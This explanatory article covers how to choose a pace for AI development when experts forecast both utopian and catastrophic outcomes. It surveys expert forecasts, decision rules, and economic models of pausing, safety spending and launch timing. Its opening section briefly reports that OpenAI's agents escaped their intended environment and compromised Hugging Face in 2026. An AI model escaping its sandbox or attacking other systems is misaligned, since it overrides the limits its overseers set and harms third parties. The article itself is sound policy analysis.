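# Choosing an AI development strategy when experts expect both utopian and catastrophic outcomes

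## The decision, the forecasts and the basic terms

An AI development strategy is a policy on how fast, and under what conditions, to build artificial intelligence more capable than today's. Choosing one is hard because many AI experts assign a non-negligible probability both to enormous benefits and to AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Economists usually approach such choices through expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Critics doubt that this method works when the outcomes are so extreme and the probabilities so contested. Planners in fields such as water supply and flood defence have developed methods that do not require agreed probabilities.

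There are four broad strategies. A company or a country can race, building more capable systems as fast as money and talent allow. It can delay, by choosing a slower pace or a later date. It can pause, stopping work on the most capable ("frontier") systems for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Or it can proceed by stages, taking each step only after the systems built at the last one have passed agreed tests. In practice the strategies overlap. For example, OpenAI paused only parts of its frontier development in 2026, in response to its agents escaping their intended environment and compromising the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

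### Who decides

Laboratories make the daily choices about AI development, but many of their employees doubt that a laboratory can choose well alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that its capabilities could also outpace people's ability to understand or control it. The statement says society "may need the option to buy time". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate pace. They did not ask their employers to slow down on their own, since each company and each country is under pressure not to.

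Governments have so far answered differently. The US administration regards a slowdown as itself a threat, and Axios quoted the Treasury's reason: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China called the companies' proposal a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. One expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. So the value of any strategy depends partly on what others do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats one version of the problem as a game in which two parties must each decide whether to let AI systems start designing their own successors.

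### What the experts forecast

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known evidence that experts expect both extremes. It uses survey answers collected two years earlier. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Respondents were to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as extinction.

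Of these researchers, 64% gave a non-zero probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, though 1% on each was enough to count. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents, and 48% of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to something extremely bad, like extinction. That group is about a third of the whole sample (68% × 48%). Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least 5% to extremely good outcomes. The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one.

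Newer forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys a separate group of superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers asked for forecasts under two scenarios for 2030: a slow one, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published the figures on catastrophe, from May and June 2026, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and those on benefits, from June and July, in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means that over a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

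| Forecast of the median expert | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

Under rapid progress, the median expert also expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, against about 2% a year over the past two decades. Faster progress therefore increases both the potential benefits and the potential harms. The central forecasts of the benefits are still some way short of utopia, since life expectancy in the United States is already 79 and the panel expected people's satisfaction with their lives to stay almost flat in either scenario. Experts thought more extreme gains were possible but unlikely,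 and the median expert gave one chance in ten to growth of at least 10% in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts in an earlier wave of the survey gave, on average, an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans did.

The panel compared a world in which progress turns out slow with one in which it turns out fast, and progress can be slow because the research is hard. It did not estimate the effect of one country pausing while a rival keeps building, so the gap between 2% and 10% should not be read as the benefit of slowing down. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to estimating the effect of a policy. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 risks for the study, first assuming business as usual and then assuming pragmatic mitigations. They gave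 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual, and five with mitigations. The threshold for a catastrophe was around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far lower than LEAP's, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

Researchers also disagree about strategy. Grace and colleagues asked which pace of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, assuming any change affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one. By November 2026, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, had reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used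 different questions and different respondents, so comparing them gives only weak evidence of how far.

### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

Averaged forecasts can give weight to both very good and very bad outcomes for two reasons. Individuals may be uncertain, as when one person gives 10% to extinction and 20% to a golden age, or they may disagree, as when one person is certain of disaster and another is certain of triumph. The figures of 64%, 48% and 59% describe uncertainty within individuals. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that uncertainty within individuals and disagreement between them each account for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts.

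Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI can differ enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some individual researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade; Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date; and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These three estimates differ partly because the researchers were answering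 different questions.

The rest of the disagreement seems to come from different models of what AI is. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs fall into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that general AI should come soon. Experts in the second see future AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own. The sample is small, with a 10% response rate, and included few safety researchers. If the pattern holds, averaging the two groups' probabilities will not resolve their disagreement about what AI is.

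A decision-maker with one probability distribution, however wide, can calculate an expected value from it. A government that listens to both groups in the adversarial collaboration must first choose how to pool their probabilities, and neither group believes the plain average of about 10%.

### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in how a question is asked can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The two events look nearly identical, yet the forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had first seen example odds of rare events,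 such as death by lightning.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Researchers at University College London (UCL) instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concluded that existential threat was not the main concern. This is compatible with the first survey's findings, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more from day to day about misinformation, which 86% of the respondents to Grace and colleagues thought deserved substantial or extreme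 concern.

Estimates depend just as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a nearly identical question. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 59 attendees of a meeting on existential security gave a median of 25% in February 2026, with answers from 5% to 95%. The people at both events had chosen to attend because they were interested in the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers may have the opposite bias, since they may have entered the field because they were optimistic about it.

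The 5% median does hold up under one good test. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Katja Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to answer out of alarm. Their median was also 5%. She concedes, however, that nobody knows how much of that 5% represents literal extinction and how much represents a loss of human control or some other very bad outcome.

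Forecasters have a partial track record on short-range questions about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability were mostly accurate a year ahead. The LEAP experts did less well in spring 2026, when they forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the evaluation group METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. These results are little help in judging forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions, and the outcome of a single century cannot show whether 2% or 10% was the better estimate.

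### The basic terms

Decision theorists use "risk" more narrowly than most people do. They say a person faces risk when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, as in a bet on a fair die. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model of the situation or the value of the outcomes. Parents face deep uncertainty when they choose a school subject for a child with the job market of 2060 in mind. By these definitions, what is commonly called "extinction risk" from AI is mostly a matter of deep uncertainty.

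The decision rules are easiest to understand with a small example. A stallholder at a fair must choose the day before whether to stock ice cream, tea and cakes, or a mixture. The takings depend on the weather, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of sun.

| Stock | Sun | Rain | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | £300 | £0 | £210 | £130 |
| Mixture | £200 | £70 | £161 | £100 |
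| Tea and cakes | £130 | £130 | £130 | £170 |

Ice cream has the higher **expected value**, at 0.7 × £300 + 0.3 × £0 = £210. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons in the same way about AI. He writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population.

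**Expected utility** is expected value calculated on a utility scale, which can make each further gain count for less. For example, the first £100 matters more than the third to a stallholder with rent to pay. If utility is the square root of the takings, ice cream has an expected utility of 12.1, the mixture 12.4 and tea 11.4, so the mixture ranks first on the same forecast.

**Maximin** is the rule that picks the strategy with the best worst case. A stallholder who follows it sells tea, however likely sun is, because the lowest possible takings from tea, £130, are higher than the lowest from any alternative.

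**Regret** is the gap between what a strategy yields in a given future and what the best strategy for that future would have yielded. Selling tea on a sunny day yields £130 when the best choice would have yielded £300, so the regret is £170. **Minimax regret** picks the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the mixture, at £100. The mixture doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability of sun, so a stallholder who chooses it accepts a lower average to keep regret from exceeding £100.

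**Robust satisficing** means choosing the strategy that does well enough over the widest range of futures, rather than the one that does best on average. Suppose the pitch costs £60. Tea and the mixture both cover the fee in either weather, but ice cream doesn't cover it in the rain. The stallholder would therefore rule out ice cream and choose between tea and the mixture on other grounds.

### Three complaints against expected value

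People who say that expected value "breaks down" for AI may be making any of three objections, and answering one may not answer the others.

One complaint about the calculation is that small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. The stallholder should sell ice cream if the chance of sun is above about 43% and tea if it is below, so forecasts of 45% and 42% lead to opposite choices. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI differ by far more than three percentage points. It is natural to make the same complaint about the economist Charles Jones's model, which weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. A defender can reply that the calculation is still useful because it identifies the number at which the best choice changes, and so shows what is worth finding out.

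A second, mathematical complaint is that some problems have no expected value. With a fat tail, extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. If their size grows fast enough to outpace their falling probability, the probability-weighted sum has no finite limit. If this happens for both good and bad outcomes, the total can depend on the order in which one adds the terms, so there is no expected value to compare. Better data about the probabilities would not solve this problem. One could solve it by limiting how good or bad an outcome can count, but one would have to justify the limit.

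The third is that nobody can supply agreed probabilities. The sum may be finite and the arithmetic correct, yet one group enters 20% and another 0.12%, and neither has a track record that would compel the other to defer. Conitzer goes further and argues that we lack clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of self-improving AI. But AI Impacts points out that a policy is already a bet on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. This also applies to decision rules that use no probabilities. To use maximin, the stallholder needs a list of possible weather conditions, though not the chance of each, and listing only sun and rain already means ignoring a gale that would carry off the stall.

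## Jones: economic growth against the risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of human extinction in a model simple enough to solve by hand. That simplicity makes it easier to judge the complaint that small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer. In the model, a society chooses how long to run an advanced AI before switching it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption grows unusually fast, but every year of use carries some chance of killing everyone.

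### The stopping rule

Let g be the yearly growth of consumption while the AI runs, δ the yearly risk of extinction and T the number of years it runs. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). At 10% growth and 1% risk, ten years of AI would multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival.

To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Survivors then consume the same amount, c, every year for ever, and extinction has a utility of zero. If u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, and c₀ is consumption today, expected utility is proportional to

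e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT).

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best choice of T.

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times the utility that extinction would destroy. The same year raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to utility, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The society should continue while the gain is larger than the cost and stop when the two are equal. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

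v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In US estimates, a 40-year-old's life is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. That is roughly six times annual consumption per person, which is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because a year of life is better and an extra dollar adds less to it.

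With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10. Since v is only 6, the society should switch the AI on and keep it on until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

### How γ and δ change the answer

How soon people reach that point depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility has no upper limit. In this case v(c) is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 only when consumption has risen 55-fold (e⁴), which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so a society with log utility should accept a one-in-three risk of extinction.

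When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so the society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

| γ | Years of AI at δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Years of AI at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% | 0 |
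| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% | 0 |

Doubling the yearly risk to 2% lowers g/δ to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the society should never switch the AI on, whatever its γ. The answer changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7% (10% ÷ 6). Jones describes the values of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and nobody has good enough evidence to say whether the true figure is above or below 1.7%.

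At low risks, log utility also has the odd consequence that a safer AI leads to a higher chance of extinction, because the society uses it for so much longer. If the yearly risk were 0.5%, a society following the rule would run the AI for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%.

People who agree about the risk will still disagree about whether to take the gamble. A year of life is worth less, relative to consumption, to people who consume little, so the poor have more reason than the rich to accept the risk. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) quotes Jones's worry that entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

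### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model represents time more realistically. Society chooses once between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction, and the economy then grows year by year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The model gives the highest one-time risk at which adopting AI is still worthwhile.

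| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption hardly raises the cut-off when γ is 2 or 3, because utility then has an upper limit. At γ = 2, the utility of a year of life is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7, so infinite consumption makes a year only a sixth better. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, a society should accept at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction in return for infinite consumption. Ordinary growth of 2% would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the cut-off to 7.1%. When γ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and the society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in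 return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

The upper limit on utility therefore rules out infinitely good outcomes but not infinitely bad ones, which are the subject of Martin Weitzman's theorem on climate catastrophe. Utility in this function still falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Expected utility in Jones's models stays finite partly because he gives extinction a utility of zero and leaves out futures in which people survive in misery.

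Longer lives would justify taking much more risk. If AI also halved mortality, so that people lived for 200 years on average, the cut-off would rise from 4.9% to 29.0% at γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. The rise is this large because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do. In the model, impatience (net of births) and mortality together discount the future at 2% a year. Halving mortality lowers this rate to 1.5%, which makes the same stream of utility worth a third more, and that gain alone would justify accepting a 25% risk of extinction.

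Doubling life expectancy is a very generous assumption. The LEAP survey's median forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 is only ten years higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Putting those ten years into Jones's formula, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, raises the cut-off from 5% to between 10% and 11%.

Giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the cut-off. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cut-off from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every future generation would live longer.

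### A stricter planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first posted in 2025), Growiec and Prettner ask the same question about an AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy. They assume that growth then rises to 30% a year and that a benevolent planner discounts the future at 3%. With log utility, the planner would tolerate a 45% risk of immediate extinction. At γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would tolerate a 0.28% risk, and at γ = 2, about 0.001%.

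That last figure is over 4,000 times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same γ, even though Growiec and Prettner assume growth three times as fast. Most of the gap comes from how the two models value a year of life. Jones bases this value on what people will give up to avoid small risks of death. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing only this value to 6 in their calculation raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

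Jones's figure is better supported by evidence, since nobody gives up close to 430 years of consumption to live one more year. But that evidence concerns individuals facing small risks. His models treat the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and he acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Growiec and Prettner likewise warn that economists do not know whether a measure of how people smooth their spending over time also describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

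They also consider an AI that is safe at first and causes extinction later. With γ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over, because a 3% discount rate gives almost no weight to anything that far in the future. If the danger instead kept growing with consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

### Adding a pause

In Jones's model, society can only use AI or refuse it. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year when AI is not in use, so society gives up less growth by refusing AI. This shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15, assuming near-log utility, 10% growth with AI and a 1% yearly risk of extinction.

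Houlden also adds a pause before deployment, during which safety research lowers the risk. He first looks at a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, after which AI delivers 30% growth. In most cases the pause reduces welfare, by up to about 0.4%, because it delays the growth. It helps only when extra consumption loses value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. The gain can then reach 3.27%.

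Houlden next lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the results first posted, the best pause was 5 or 13 years in some cases, and not pausing was best in many others. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the original code had sometimes produced a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. With the new code, a pause is worthwhile in two cases. The post still shows the original table, which is not reliable evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile.

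The value of a pause depends mostly on how much a year of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator could promise without knowing this. In the paper's scenario, which uses judgments from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57 to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1%. If the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The regulator also promises to delay development by no more than a year, because a rival might catch up. If safety research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both the risk below the ceiling and the delay within a year.

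These models assume that a society without advanced AI is safe from extinction, which favours caution. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that dangerous technologies may already exist. Faster progress could then reduce the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and making societies rich enough to pay for safety. Jones's assumption that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, noted in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), also favours caution.

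### Sensitivity as information

In Jones's models, expected utility is finite when γ is above 1, and each set of inputs gives a definite answer. But the answers range from using AI for 40 years to never using it, depending on inputs that nobody can measure well.

A defender of expected utility can reply that the exercise is meant to find this out. Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions and should help people think more clearly about the trade-off. The cut-offs help to show which disagreements matter. Suppose we treat the two estimates from the adversarial collaboration, 20% from the concerned group and 0.12% from the sceptical group, roughly as one-time risks. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cut-off is 4.9%, so the sceptical group should adopt AI and the concerned group should refuse it. If AI would also halve mortality, the cut-off is 29% and both groups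 should adopt it. With Growiec and Prettner's value of life, both should refuse. The decision therefore depends on these other assumptions as well as on the probability of extinction, and the two groups could agree on what to do while still disagreeing about that probability.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a sensitive calculation is useless, but it is less help to a government that has to act soon. Progress in medicine could show within some years whether AI is likely to lengthen lives a great deal, and economists can estimate γ from how people behave towards ordinary risks. The yearly risk of extinction is much harder to learn, because a society that runs the AI and survives learns only that the risk was below 100%, and each further year of survival adds only a little evidence.

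### How much to spend on safety

The result varies much less when the question is how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of income people should spend on making it less dangerous. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

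The best level of spending depends on three quantities. If s is the share of income that goes to safety,

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk of extinction × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low values: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8% of GDP.

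The full model allows for diminishing returns to spending. In its baseline, the risk is 1% over a decade, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The optimum stays above 5% when Jones changes the inputs one at a time, for example by halving the risk or the value of life. These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises optimal spending in the baseline to 29.5% of GDP.

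Jones then draws 10 million random combinations of inputs, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is best in 65% of them, and the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. If the risk can be as high as 10%, spending at least 1% is best in 87% of combinations. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, even with log utility. This is the most that complete safety would be worth, not a budget for research that might fail.

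Spending is an easier question than deployment because a society can buy some safety without giving up the benefits of AI. A mistake about the inputs then costs a few per cent of income, whereas a mistake about deployment could forfeit a golden age or kill everyone. However, the 65% is a share of the combinations that Jones chose to simulate, not the probability that spending is worthwhile, and he kept γ at 2 throughout. The best amount is zero in 33% of the draws, usually because the risk is very low and money does little to reduce it. Spending nothing would also be best at the sceptical group's 0.12%, with baseline values for everything else. For anyone who puts the risk near 1% and thinks safety research works reasonably well, the model supports spending at least 1% of GDP on that research, whether AI development is fast or slow.

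## Bostrom: when to launch superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is about when to launch superintelligence, whereas Jones's stopping rule is about when a society should switch off a dangerous AI. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who has long warned about human extinction, but in this working paper he counts only the interests of people alive today, which he calls the person-affecting standpoint. He leaves for later work the impersonal standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live in the future.

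Bostrom compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. He expects a successful superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so refusing to build it would also lead to deaths.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence at once or never does. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises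 life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so the launch is worthwhile at any risk below about 97%.

This limit depends heavily on the medical gains. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. A gain of ten years, which is the gap between the LEAP survey's forecasts for rapid and slow progress, would lower it to 20%. If people lived for 60 more years and each year was twice as good as a year today, the limit would rise to 67%.

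### Waiting for a safer launch

A society can also wait while researchers make the system safer, though people go on dying in the meantime. Let P be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and r the rate at which research reduces it. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about r × P. But each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during that year, and so of missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P. Writing m₀ for the death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ for the rate after it (1/1,400), the gain and the cost balance when

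r × P = m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁.

The small term m₁ accounts for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. Rearranging shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is equivalent to Bostrom's formula for the best date.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points, against a loss of 2.0 points (2.5% × 80%). Waiting is therefore barely worthwhile, and the best delay is only eight months. The table gives Bostrom's delays for other cases, with the risk at which to launch under the rule.

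| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
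| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* misprints the 31.4 years as 14.3. A reader found the error by rerunning the model for the forum discussion of the paper.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves. With progress of 99% a year, research removes nearly all the danger within a year, so waiting longer adds little safety. The longest delays come at intermediate rates, when research reduces the risk fast enough to justify waiting but needs many years to remove most of it.

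### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then also assumes that future years are discounted at 3%, that life after the launch is twice as good as life today, and that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Risk starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
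|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Diminishing value of life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting lowers the now-or-never limit sharply because most of the promised benefit lies centuries away. At a 3% discount rate, a further 1,400 years of life is worth 33 years in today's terms, compared with 18 for the ordinary 40 years, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

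The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. Even if life became a thousand times better, people facing a high risk would still want to wait for research that improved their chance of reaching it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future also favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom models the diminishing value of life-years with the same kind of utility function as Jones, setting γ to 0.26, a typical value in health economics. This value can't be compared with Jones's values of 1 to 3 because it applies to years of life rather than consumption. A γ of 0.26 makes the planner only slightly more cautious. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the planner still launches when the risk is 21%.

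Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off also favours an earlier launch. Old and sick people may die before a safer launch, and people with poor lives have less to lose. One could object that people over 70 have already had a full life, so the young should get more weight, which would justify a longer delay. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem to add little because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

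### Fast to the capability, then a short pause

Safety research probably advances unevenly. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once a system capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the capability is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 10% a year until then. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next 12 months, before progress slows again. The best plan is to pause for 3.6 months after the capability arrives if the risk starts at 20%, and for 1.3 years if it starts at 50%.

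A planner who could also bring the capability forward would do so. With a starting risk of 20%, the planner would skip the five-year wait, pause for 1.3 years and then launch. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At his assumed rates, the risk at launch would be about 10.5%, compared with 8.2% on the original timetable, but the benefits would arrive four years sooner.

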